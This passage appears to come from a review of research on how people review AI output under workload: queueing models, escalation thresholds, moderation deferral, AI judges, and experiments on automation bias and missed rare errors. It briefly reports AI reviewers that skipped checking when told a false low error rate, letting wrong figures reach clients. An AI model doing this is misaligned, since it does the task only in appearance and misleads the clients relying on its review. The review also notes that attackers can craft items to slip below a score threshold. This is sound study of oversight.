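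If people give up while they wait, the best order changes again. Atar, Giat and Shimkin (2010), in *The cμ/θ Rule for Many-Server Queues with Abandonment*, show that a large overloaded team minimises the cost of waiting by ranking classes on cμ/θ, where θ is the rate at which people in that class give up. The team serves the top classes fully and leaves the lowest unserved. Because θ is in the denominator, the rule favours patient people. Suppose two kinds of claim are equally costly to delay and equally quick to review, but one group gives up after 10 days on average and the other after 40. The rule serves the second group, because people in the first soon leave and then no longer add to the cost of waiting.

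An insurer that counts only the people still in its queue would therefore get the best result by neglecting those who give up soonest. Atar and colleagues show how to correct for this by charging a penalty each time someone leaves. If the penalty is the only cost, the ranking becomes penalty × μ, where μ is the service rate, and patience no longer affects it. To use this ranking, the operator first has to decide how large the penalty for a lost claim should be.

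Many teams now use software to assign classes, and it sometimes misclassifies items. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adapts the generalised rule to this situation by giving each predicted class the average delay cost of the items placed in it. Suppose 5% of the items labelled routine are in fact urgent and have 20 times the delay cost. The average daily delay cost per item in the routine pile is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95, nearly double that of a truly routine item. The adapted rule is optimal as the load approaches capacity, provided that the operator knows how often the classifier confuses one class with another, which requires checking a sample of the routine pile.

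### Demand that keeps growing

All of these measures assume that the surge ends. Naito proves that when demand keeps growing at a compound rate and total review time is fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of demand admitted to review shrinks in proportion. If demand doubles every year, a team that can review everything today can review half next year, a quarter the year after and about 3% after five years. If the 100 reviewers still look at every item, the 48 minutes they now spend on each falls to a minute and a half after five years, and the review becomes nominal. If demand rises by only 10% a year, the share that can be reviewed halves about every seven years.

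Naito prefers a limit on submissions to one-off relief because a limit slows growth. A limit per person, however, stops growth only if the number of people filing stops growing too. Submitters also adapt. Naito cites the European Patent Office, which charges extra for each claim beyond the fifteenth. After it introduced such fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

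A limit on the number of submissions doesn't limit their length, so Naito combines it with a score that makes long and complicated ones more costly to file. In the median run of a 30-year simulation, the share of demand beyond capacity after ten years is 82% with hiring alone, 63% with a limit on submissions, and 50% with the limit and the score. After 20 years it is above 90% in all three cases. Naito assumed the growth rates behind these figures, and no institution has tried the scheme.

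The design needs a route for people with good reason to exceed the limits, and that route also has limited capacity. In Naito's illustration, submitters must wait at an office that checks their identity for each extra submission. If 500 people a day ask for an exception and the office can verify 400, a second queue forms in front of the first and grows by 100 people a day. Each exception granted also needs a reviewer, which leaves less review time for submissions within the limits.

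## Mathematical models of people reviewing AI output

The calculations so far assume that each review takes a fixed time or happens at one of two speeds. But a person checking AI output may spend an hour on one draft, a minute on the next and no time on a third. Software that selects which items a person reviews makes a similar choice. Four recent papers work out the best way to make these choices when reviewers are short of time.

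### Faster drafts and longer waits

Bartolucci and Vivo consider a team that can do a task by hand or let an AI system draft it. An AI-drafted task takes r hours of human time to check, plus R hours to correct if an error escapes the check. They model the team as a single reviewer whose tasks arrive at random, so the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait before work on a task begins.

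In their example, a task takes one hour by hand on average, and the times vary little, with a squared coefficient of variation (c_s² in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula) of 0.10. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour. Reviewers miss an error in 15% of tasks, and correcting it takes another 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The mean human time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the squared coefficient of variation rises to 1.25, because half of the team's time now goes to the 15% of tasks that need correcting.

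| Arrivals, as a share of what the team can do by hand | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 76% | 105 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 90% | 297 minutes | 187 minutes |

At 50%, the team has plenty of slack. Saving nine minutes on each task does little for the queue, while an occasional long correction holds up everyone behind it. At 90%, the same nine minutes more than double the team's slack, which outweighs the uneven task times. In general, AI drafting shortens the wait only if

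(1 + c_A²)/(1 + c_H²) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − ρ_A)/(1 − ρ_H)

where τ is the mean human time per task, c² its squared coefficient of variation and ρ the utilisation. The subscript H stands for work by hand and A for work with AI drafts. In the example the left side is 2.05. The right side is 1.59 in the table's first row and 3.25 in its last.

The wait in the table excludes the time spent on the task itself, which is shorter with AI. When that time is included, AI drafting delays the average task only when arrivals are between about 48% and 67% of manual capacity, and then by little more than a minute. So a shorter mean task time can come with a longer wait, but the harm in this example is slight and depends heavily on the error rate. If half as many errors escaped the same half-hour check, AI drafting would shorten the wait at every level of demand.

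A team that is already overloaded needs AI to reduce the total human time per task. Writing p for the probability that an error escapes, the condition is

r + p × (mean correction time) < τ_H

Enough tasks must also go through AI to keep the queue stable. In the example, if arrivals exceed manual capacity by 10%, at least 61% of tasks have to go through AI. If they exceed it by more than about 18%, the queue is unstable even when AI drafts every task. Waits can be long even in a stable queue. When arrivals are 10% over manual capacity and AI drafts every task, reviewers are busy 93.5% of the time and the average wait is almost 14 hours.

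Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the condition is only as reliable as the measurement of corrections. If customers or another department fix the errors, using AI looks cheaper than it is, and the organisation may have moved the work without reducing it.

### When a draft is worth checking

A reviewer doesn't have to spend the same time on every draft. Suppose a quick look suggests that a draft has a probability π of containing an error. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, r hours of checking reduce this probability to πe^(−κr), where κ measures how fast the reviewer finds errors. With κ = 2, an hour of checking finds 86% of them. An error that escapes costs K. An hour of checking has a congestion cost of θ. (In the cμ/θ rule, θ stood for the rate at which people give up.) The reviewer chooses r to make the total cost as small as possible:

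θr + Kπe^(−κr)

When checking begins, each extra hour costs θ and reduces the expected loss from errors at the rate κKπ. If κKπ is less than θ, even the first minute isn't worth spending. Checking therefore starts only when the risk is above

π* = θ/(κK)

If a draft's initial risk π is above π*, the reviewer checks it until the remaining risk falls to π*, which takes ln(π/π*)/κ hours. So π* is both the risk below which nobody checks a draft and the risk that remains in every checked draft.

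The queue determines θ. Bartolucci and Vivo set it equal to the cost of one hour's waiting, times the arrival rate, times the rise in the average wait when the mean task takes slightly longer. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula then gives

θ = c_w λ³q / [2C(C − λτ)²]

Here c_w is the cost of an hour's waiting, τ the mean human time per task, q the mean of its square, and C the hours of work the team can do per hour. The denominator contains the square of the spare capacity, C − λτ, so halving the spare capacity quadruples the congestion cost if nothing else changes. Spare capacity depends on how long reviewers spend checking, so the model's solution is a value of θ that leads to just enough checking to produce that same θ.

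In one calculation, arrivals stay at 0.75 tasks an hour while risky drafts become more common. Each draft needs more attention, utilisation rises from 50% to 62%, and θ rises from 0.426 to 1.316. With κ = 2 and K = 2, the checking threshold π* rises from 0.106 to 0.329. Checking time falls from 31 minutes to none for a draft with a 30% risk of error, and from 52 minutes to 18 for a draft with a 60% risk. Over all drafts, these parameters imply that the average check shortens from about 32 minutes to 21 and that the share of drafts leaving with an error rises from about 9% to 32%, even though reviewers still have more than a third of their time free.

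This result assumes that K stays fixed as θ rises. If the same team corrects the errors that escape, those errors also use up reviewer time, which becomes more valuable as the queue grows. Checking a draft then saves the team time whenever π is above 1/(κ × mean correction time), however busy the team is. Corrections here take 1.5 hours on average, so the limit is one third, and the threshold of 0.329 is already close to it. Congestion therefore can't justify skipping a draft with π above one third if the same reviewers correct the errors. If other people correct them, this limit doesn't apply.

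### A threshold that rises with the backlog

Bartolucci and Vivo average the congestion cost over time, but in *Operating Imperfect AI*, Ziyao Wang and Svetlozar Rachev let it change with every arrival. Software gives each incoming task a risk score between 0 and 1. It then either decides the task itself, at an expected error cost that rises with the score, or passes it to a reviewer for a fixed fee. Waiting tasks add a cost that rises at least in proportion to the backlog.

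Let V(n) be the lowest expected future cost when n tasks are with the reviewers. One more task raises it by V(n + 1) − V(n), which is the congestion cost of escalating that task. (The paper calls it the shadow price of capacity.) The software should escalate when

error cost(s) ≥ fee + V(n + 1) − V(n)

Each added task delays more work when the queue is long, so the right side grows with n. The escalation threshold, the score at which the two sides are equal, therefore rises too. In the paper's simulation, the error cost is 50s² and the fee is 2, so the threshold is 0.2 when the congestion cost is 0, 0.49 when it is 10 and 0.8 when it is 30. When the congestion cost is above 48, the software decides every task itself, including those it is least sure about.

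The model also covers periods when the software is less reliable, for example because the material it handles has changed. The same score then means a higher error cost, which is a reason to escalate more. But the operator can also expect more escalations soon, so each place in the queue is worth more, which is a reason to escalate less. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if the error cost rises at every score by at least as much as the congestion cost rises at any backlog.

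That condition is hard to meet. In the simulation, the error cost doubles from 50s² to 100s² when the software is unreliable, so it doesn't rise at a score of zero. The proof therefore covers the simulation only if the congestion cost doesn't rise either. The threshold did fall in the simulation, so it can fall when the condition fails, but an operator can't rely on that.

The simulation compares three policies when tasks arrive at ten a minute and five reviewers can together decide six a minute. The average cost is 58.37 with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with a threshold that follows the backlog, and 26.05 with one that also follows the software's reliability. With the fixed threshold, however, the reviewers had only 0.22 tasks among them on average, so they were idle nearly all the time. A fixed threshold of 0.3 would keep them busy about 70% of the time. If the reported costs are per minute,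 which fits the other parameters, its average cost would be about 23, lower than that of the supposedly optimal policy. The simulation therefore doesn't show how much an operator gains by moving the threshold with the backlog.

The paper's most useful result for planning applies when the operator limits the expected cost of automated errors. Tasks that score above a threshold must then go to a person, whatever the backlog, and the threshold is lower when the software is unreliable. If these mandatory reviews arrive faster on average than the team can complete them, no policy can both respect the limit and keep the queue from growing forever.

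With the simulation's figures, a limit that lets the software decide tasks with scores up to 0.3 in normal times would let it decide those with scores up to about 0.24 in unreliable ones. People must review 42% of tasks in normal times and 56% in unreliable ones. The software is unreliable a fifth of the time, so people review 45% of tasks on average, or 4.5 of the ten that arrive each minute. The reviewers can handle six a minute. If arrivals rise above about 13 a minute, the operator has to add reviewers, turn tasks away or accept more errors, because no choice of threshold can help.

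### Choosing which posts people see

In 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite these figures in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* and ask which posts a platform should send to people. In their model, the software can identify only a post's type, while a reviewer can tell whether that post is harmful. The software immediately keeps or removes each new post and also decides whether to send it for review. When a reviewer becomes free, the software chooses which waiting post to review next.

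If nobody reviews a post, the software has to rely on the average for its type. Suppose that wrongly keeping or wrongly removing a post does one unit of harm per period. If half the posts of some type are harmful, either choice does 0.5 units of harm per period on average. If 95% are harmful, the software removes them all and the average harm is 0.05. Multiplying by the number of periods for which people would view the post gives the harm that a prompt review could prevent. The software sends the post for review if

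w × preventable harm ≥ number of posts of that type already waiting

where w is a weight that sets how much the platform values accuracy relative to delay. Lykouris and Weng use 1/√(number of types × longest viewing time). With two types that people view for 100 periods, w is about 0.07. The left side is then 3.5 for the evenly split type and 0.35 for the type that is 95% harmful. At most four posts of the first type wait at any time, and a post of the second type joins the queue only if no other is waiting.

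Earlier research on when software should pass a decision to a person, known as *learning to defer*, usually assumes that each referral carries a fixed penalty and that the answer comes back immediately. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the penalty grows with the queue, and the delay in each answer depends on what the software has already sent. The queue matters even in their simplest example, where all posts are of one type, one arrives each period, and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average. No fixed rule works well there, because sending every post makes the backlog grow until reviewers reach posts that people have stopped viewing, and sending none leaves the reviewers with nothing to do.

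Both of these policies do worse than an idealised benchmark with the same review capacity and no delays, and their loss per period grows in proportion to how long people view a post. Under the queue-based rule, the loss grows only with the square root of that time. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic policy can do better than this in general, even if it knows the average harm of every type of post.

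The software also learns how harmful each type is from the reviewers' answers, but only for the types it sends them. In one example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, and the software starts with no information about videos. People view a video for a much shorter time than a text, so reviewing a video prevents less harm. The reviewers always work on the longest queue, which is always the texts, so with high probability they never see a video. With no data, the software estimates the average harm of a video as zero and keeps every video.

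Like many learning algorithms, the software in this example treats a poorly known type of post as worth reviewing until the data show otherwise. That fails here because the videos enter the queue but never reach the front. Lykouris and Weng add a priority queue, which reviewers handle before anything else. The software sends a post there when its estimates are too uncertain to determine whether posts of that type should stay up or come down. The priority queue never holds more than one post, so it uses little capacity. Without it, the most harmful material on the platform would stay online by default, no matter how many text posts were reviewed.

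### An AI judge before the human reviewer

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, study a workplace where a person must approve everything before release. AI workers produce drafts, and a second AI system, the judge, can check a draft before it reaches a person. If the judge or the person rejects a draft, the AI workers start again.

In their illustration, 30% of drafts are wrong. The judge rejects 10% of the correct drafts and lets through 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, it passes 63 correct and 6 wrong, so a person who sees only these 69 approves 91% of them, compared with 70% without the judge. The same reviewers can therefore release 30% more work. Because the judge also rejects seven correct drafts, the AI workers have to produce about 159 drafts for every 100 releases, instead of 143.

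Whether this trade is worth making depends on which resource is scarce. The next table applies Lin and Zhang's formulas to their own example, treating its rates as hourly. Five AI workers each produce 20 drafts an hour, three judges each check 30, and a human reviewer checks 10.

| Human reviewers | Releases an hour, no judge | Judge used as much as possible | Best mix | Share of drafts sent to the judge in the best mix |
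|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 100% |
| 7 | 49 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 92% |
| 9 | 63 | 63.7 | 67.7 | 32% |
| 10 | 70 | 63.7 | 70 | 0% |

With five human reviewers, review is the bottleneck, and every draft should go through the judges. With seven, the judges are fully occupied, and the remaining drafts go straight to the reviewers. With nine, the AI workers are already producing as much as they can, so redoing a correct draft that the judges sent back takes the place of producing a new one, and the best policy leaves the judges partly idle. With ten, the reviewers can check everything the AI workers produce, and using the judges as much as possible reduces releases by 9%.

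The judge helps only if it rejects wrong drafts more often than correct ones, but how much to use it depends on more than its accuracy. With the same error rates, it raises output by 30% in the first row and lowers it in the last. However, AI workers are often cheap to add, and if there are enough of them to handle the rejected drafts, leaving judges idle is never optimal in the model.

When there are two kinds of work, the best use of the judge may also reverse, depending on whether people or AI workers are scarce. In Lin and Zhang's example, the judge is strict on the first kind, rejecting 15% of correct drafts and 90% of wrong ones, and lenient on the second, rejecting 5% and 60%. If people are scarce, the judge should concentrate on the first kind, because 95% of the drafts it passes are correct, against 85% for the second. If AI workers are scarce, it should concentrate on the second,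 because fewer of its rejections are mistakes. In intermediate cases, the best policy divides the judge's time between the two.

In an extension, people explain what was wrong when they reject a draft, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, but the judge does not. It can then be best to send some new drafts straight to people, so that the AI workers get feedback, and to save the judge for second attempts. By Lin and Zhang's formula, this is best only if more than about 62% of first drafts are wrong. At that error rate, improving the AI workers may be more urgent than deciding how to schedule the judge.

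### Why less review can be the best response

In the first three models, a longer queue makes it optimal for people to review fewer items, or to review them less. This result doesn't depend on reviewers being lazy, tired or too trusting of the software. The benefit of a review depends on the item, while the total delay it causes depends on how much work is waiting behind it. As the queue lengthens, people first stop reviewing the items that gain least from review. In Lin and Zhang's model, people still check everything before release, and congestion changes only how many drafts the judge sees.

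Reviewers who check less on busy days are therefore not necessarily careless, and telling them to be more careful may have little effect. An operator can lower the threshold π* = θ/(κK) by reducing arrivals or adding reviewers, which lowers θ, or by giving reviewers tools that find errors faster, which raises κ. A regulator can lower it by making errors more expensive for the operator, which raises K.

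The models differ on what happens to an item that nobody reviews. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the draft goes out unchanged, so a program change or a reply to a customer would be approved automatically. In Wang and Rachev's, the software's decision to approve or refuse stands. In Lykouris and Weng's, the software chooses whichever error does less harm on average for that type of post, so the default depends on how the platform weighs one kind of harm against the other.

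An operator may count only the harm it pays for. Suppose an insurer's AI drafts decisions on £1,000 claims. Paying a bad claim costs the insurer £1,000. Refusing a good one costs the claimant £1,000, but the insurer may lose only £50 on average in handling complaints. With the same θ and κ, the checking threshold is 20 times as high for refusals as for payments. If reviewers check payments when the risk of error is above 2%, they check refusals only when it is above 40%. This rule would be optimal for the insurer, but most wrongful refusals would go out unchecked.

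The same can happen on a platform. Suppose 40% of the posts of some type are harmful. If the platform counts wrongful approvals and wrongful removals as equally bad, it keeps the unreviewed posts, because keeping them does an average of 0.4 units of harm per post and removing them does 0.6. If it counts a wrongful removal as half as bad as a wrongful approval, the average harm from removal falls to 0.3, so it removes all the unreviewed posts.

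Lin and Zhang's result also changes when the items come from outside. In their model, the operator stops using the judge when false rejections take up too much of the AI workers' time, because the operator pays for that time. If the judge screens benefit claims or scientific papers, the people who submitted them do the extra work. The operator sees only the reviewer time it saves, so it has little reason to stop using the judge.

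An operator can also set θ too low by ignoring how delays affect claimants. Reviewers then check each item so thoroughly that the extra accuracy doesn't justify the longer wait for people later in the queue.

The first three models also rely on risk estimates, which may be wrong. If a harmful item gets a low score, no one reviews it, so no one discovers the error. Wrong scores can also slow the reviews that do take place. *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025) models radiologists who read scans that AI has sorted into suspected positives and negatives. The AI's label influences their first impression, so they spend more time on the cases it has misclassified. Accounting for this extra time can change which group they should read first.

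Bartolucci and Vivo point out that in fraud detection or content moderation, attackers who learn the score threshold can design items to fall just below it. They suggest adding some randomness to the choice of items to check. Checking a random sample also lets reviewers estimate how many errors get past the threshold. If 1,000 items a day fall below the threshold and reviewers check 20 of them at random, they will find about 22 errors in 22 working days if the error rate is 5%, and about 44 if it is 10%. That difference is large enough to tell the two rates apart.

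None of the four papers estimates its reviewers' behaviour from a working team's records. Bartolucci and Vivo chose their parameters to illustrate the mechanism, and the other papers test their policies in simulations. Reviewers are always right in all the models except Bartolucci and Vivo's, where they find errors at a constant rate. Wang and Rachev leave fatigue for later research. If tired reviewers find errors half as fast, κ halves and the checking threshold doubles, so fatigue would add to the effect of congestion.

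An organisation could collect the data for Bartolucci and Vivo's model by recording how long people spend on each AI-drafted task, including any corrections made weeks later. The variability of that time is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on a few long corrections. A short pilot will miss many of these corrections because the errors won't have surfaced yet, so AI drafting will look faster and more predictable than it is.

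## Reviewers under load: field measurements and experiments

The waiting-time formulas use a fixed speed for each reviewer, but people change pace when work piles up and may also change how they check. The best measurements of pace come from hospitals, where computers log the time of each transport, order and discharge. Most of the evidence on missed errors comes from experiments in which researchers plant mistakes and count how many the participants catch.

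### How hospital staff respond to load

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied two very different jobs at a large US teaching hospital. The first was moving patients around the building, which takes about 13 minutes a trip. Load, the share of transporters who were busy, averaged 76%. Over 17,000 trips, a 20% rise in load was associated with trips about 3% faster, after adjustment for route, equipment, time of day and the individual transporter.

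They also measured *overwork*, the extent to which load over the previous four hours had exceeded its usual level. After four hours with load 0.1 above that level, a trip took 0.9% longer. A 20% rise in load is about 0.15, so if the rise lasts four hours, fatigue cancels nearly half of the gain in speed. The hospital kept no record of patients taken to the wrong place, so nobody knows whether the faster trips were worse.

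The second job was heart and chest surgery, with 2,740 patients admitted between 2003 and 2006 who stayed 13 days on average. Load was the share of beds in use, and a 10% rise shortened stays by about 20%. But each percentage point of extra load over the week before a patient's admission lengthened the stay by 2%. If a unit that is normally 78% full runs at 88% for a week, these estimates imply that the current load shortens stays by 22% and the previous week's extra load lengthens them by 25%, so the length of stay barely changes.

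Overwork also led to more deaths in hospital. A rise of 0.1 in overwork went with a rise of 2.2 percentage points in the death rate, from an average of 6.8%, or about a third more deaths. The paper's abstract gives this as "2%", which is easy to misread as a relative increase. The estimate is imprecise, and the odds of death could be anywhere from about 7% to 90% higher. Load on its own had no clear effect on deaths in hospital, but it led to earlier discharges. Each day of early discharge raised the odds of dying in the following month by 14%, which is less than one extra death per 1,000 because so few discharged patients died.

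Staff can't keep speeding up as the load rises. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, which uses two years of data from 203 Californian hospitals, finds an N-shaped pattern. As occupancy rises, patients at first stay longer. Past a tipping point, hospitals discharge people early and stays shorten. Above 93% occupancy, stays lengthen again, apparently because the remaining patients need more care. A review team that clears its easy files first during a backlog should likewise expect its average review to take longer once the hard ones are left, even if nobody is tired. The study estimates that bringing in flexible staff at high occupancy could have saved these hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months. Because it measures length of stay, it counts an early discharge as faster service whether or not the patient was ready to leave.

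When an emergency department is busy, its staff slow down in some ways and speed up in others. *Doctors Under Load* (Batt and Terwiesch, 2012) analysed 108,014 visits to the main emergency department of a large US hospital. Among patients who arrived between 3pm and 11pm, average treatment time rose from 3.2 to 3.9 hours as the waiting room filled, then fell to 3.3 hours when it was fullest. Treatment slowed because many patients shared the same staff and equipment. Under high load, doctors took 26% longer to place their first order for a patient, and nurses took 11% longer to deliver medicines.

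The speedup came mainly from starting work early. Triage nurses, who assess patients on arrival, ordered an average of 0.9 tests per patient when the department was crowded, compared with 0.3 when it was quiet, so the laboratory could process them while patients waited. Doctors in the main department seldom cut the number of tests, but staff in the fast-track area for minor cases did so more often. Batt and Terwiesch didn't measure the quality of care, though they cite research that links crowding to delays in antibiotics and pain relief.

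Starting early is the most attractive of these responses for a review office because it saves reviewer time without making the review less careful. A clerk or a program can request missing documents while a file waits, but some of the requests will be unnecessary, just as triage nurses order some tests the doctor wouldn't have wanted.

### Why a plan based on the sprint rate fails

Suppose a lone reviewer normally takes five minutes per item, or 12 items an hour. The reviewer works 10% faster than normal under pressure, but 10% slower than normal after a long stretch of it. These percentages are illustrative. The M/M/1 formula gives the following average waits.

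| Reviewer's pace | Reviews an hour | Wait at 10.8 arrivals an hour | Wait at 12 arrivals an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 | 45 minutes | grows without limit |
| Sprinting | 13.2 | 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Tired | 10.8 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

A manager who times the reviewer on a busy morning records 13.2 reviews an hour. At that rate the queue can apparently take 12 items an hour instead of 10.8 with the same 45-minute wait, so the manager accepts 11% more work. When the reviewer tires and slows to 10.8 reviews an hour, the backlog grows by 1.2 items an hour, or 9.6 in an eight-hour day. After 20 working days, 192 items are waiting, and a new one waits nearly 18 working hours.

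Cutting arrivals back to 10.8 an hour doesn't clear the backlog of 192 items, because a tired reviewer can only just keep up with new ones. The backlog starts to shrink when the reviewer recovers, and then takes another 20 working days to clear at the normal pace. A reviewer who can't rest with that many items waiting may not recover.

A trial has to last long enough to show the slowdown. The overwork measure that best fitted the data covered four hours for the transporters and seven days for the surgical unit. A trial of two or three days might therefore record only the initial speedup. A team that plans to work faster through a ten-day surge needs a pace it can hold for all ten days.

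Ignoring changes of pace can also make a model overstate congestion. Batt and Terwiesch found this in simulations of their emergency department that used fixed treatment times. The error could lead a hospital to buy more capacity than it needs.

### Time pressure and AI advice

Hospital records show what people do when the stakes are real, but seldom whether a particular decision was right. They can show that slightly more patients died, but not which ones were sent home too soon. In an experiment, the researcher writes the questions and so knows the right answers. But experiments are short, so they can measure how people speed up under load but rarely the exhaustion that follows.

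In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 people to choose medicines for fictional aliens by applying a list of rules. Participants worked for 20 minutes, and some saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Some received advice from an AI, which recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The table gives results without and with the timer. A best answer scores 1 and a second-best one 0.5.

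| When the advice appeared | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Share of flawed advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| With the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person's own first answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

When participants saw the advice together with the puzzle, the timer nearly doubled their speed and hardly changed their score. They accepted far more of the flawed advice, but most advice was good, so accepting it quickly was a sensible way to save time. The AI alone would have scored 0.70, so the timer cut the participants' contribution from 0.07 to 0.04. An office that tracks only overall accuracy would barely notice that its reviewers were catching far fewer errors.

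Asking people to answer before seeing advice made them less likely to accept flawed advice under pressure. It also raised the time per puzzle from 41 to 55 seconds, which would cut capacity by a quarter in a review queue. An operator who introduces this safeguard during a surge therefore lengthens the queue, and the longer queue adds to the pressure.

Reviewers may keep hurrying after a surge in workload ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off between five-minute blocks. People who had worked under the timer stayed fast once it was gone. The researchers found no significant rise in the acceptance of flawed advice under time pressure, perhaps because the habit of working fast had carried over into the blocks without a timer.

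In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their overall performance and reduced the effect of time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to change a correct answer. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's estimate. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

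Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed, and some researchers found that people relied on automation less when short of time. Swaroop and colleagues cite work suggesting that the effect depends on when time runs short. People who had already formed an opinion usually relied less on advice when they had less time to reconsider, but a reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation before opening the file has not yet formed one. Most software that recommends a decision for a person to confirm shows the recommendation first, so time pressure is likely to push reviewers towards whatever it proposes, whether approval or refusal.

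### Errors in AI-written text

A reviewer checking a recommendation judges one answer, but an error in an AI-written reply may be a single wrong sentence in a fluent page. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, so reviewers caught about a quarter to a third of them.

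*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, while AI judges were much worse at catching omissions than false statements. An operator who has an AI judge screen work before human reviewers see it, as in Lin and Zhang's model, may therefore leave people to find most of the omissions.

People also notice errors without acting on them. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants checked responses from a language model, some with a planted fault, and could request changes. They said they had noticed the fault in 50% of the faulty responses but named it in their request in only 38%. When the model had first asked clarifying questions, these figures were 40% and 30%, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants who were asked questions named 23% of the faults close to something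 the model had asked about and 37% of the others. Being asked about something seems to reassure people that the model has dealt with it.

Better presentation can make checking faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people verifying the work of AI agents. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large consequences. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. An operator who measures only review time would count the faster reviews as a gain in capacity.

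These experiments didn't vary the workload, so they show what reviewers miss without the pressure of a long queue. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time available and urges other researchers to do the same. It also cites earlier work in which people who spent little time on a writing task were more influenced by an opinionated AI assistant.

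Careful review reduces errors, but it takes time. *For the record*, a survey of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing notes.

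Automatic drafting can also create unnecessary review work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City. The system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received an answer, and overall use of the drafts was 19.4%.

How hard a reviewer looks also depends on how many errors the reviewer expects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI models as reviewers. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, all 40 reviews looked something up. When it gave a false rate of 3%, 29 of 40 looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went to the client with a wrong figure. The false rate cut checking by 21 minutes per draft but added 135 minutes of later repairs. People may react differently, but a vendor's claim that its drafts are 97% accurate could have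 the same effect on them. Reviewers may also habituate with long exposure. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds signs of this among people who review AI-written code, whose approval rates follow a steady trend rather than changing abruptly.

### When errors are rare

As AI drafts improve, errors become rarer, and people miss rare things more often. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for a target among other objects. They missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners and describes it as stubborn. *The message matters* cites an estimate that initial breast screening misses 20–40% of cancers, and names rarity as one cause.

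If these rates held for drafts, reviewers checking 1,000 drafts would miss 35 of 500 errors when half the drafts were wrong, and three of ten when 1% were wrong. Better drafts would still mean fewer errors reaching the customer, but the same number of reviews would catch seven errors instead of 465. An operator who had tested the reviewers when errors were common would overestimate the share of errors they catch now.

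*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, explains that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, though they can still see them as well as before. Feedback on their accuracy can make this worse because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. In some realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only when people received feedback.

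The bias can run in either direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average. When 90% were cancerous, they wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy ones. The experimenters had told them the proportions, and favouring the more common answer produces more correct answers overall, so rewarding accuracy alone won't remove the bias.

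This suggests that hurried reviewers will favour whichever outcome is more common in their queue. If nearly all the drafts they see are fine, they drift towards approval. If software sends them only suspicious claims and most of those are bad, they drift towards refusal, and an honest claimant has a poor chance of approval. Because the escalation threshold sets the mix of cases reviewers see, it affects their judgment as well as their workload.

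A second opinion doesn't necessarily help. When 10% of the images showed cancer, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancers than a single student did. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right about an item, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform that pays prizes for labelling medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Participants also labelled images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and received feedback on them. They missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms when half of these known images were cancerous than when a fifth were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. With a fifth of the known images cancerous, majority votes of nine people missed 28% of the cancers. Averaging nine people's probabilities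 and correcting them against the known answers reduced this to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

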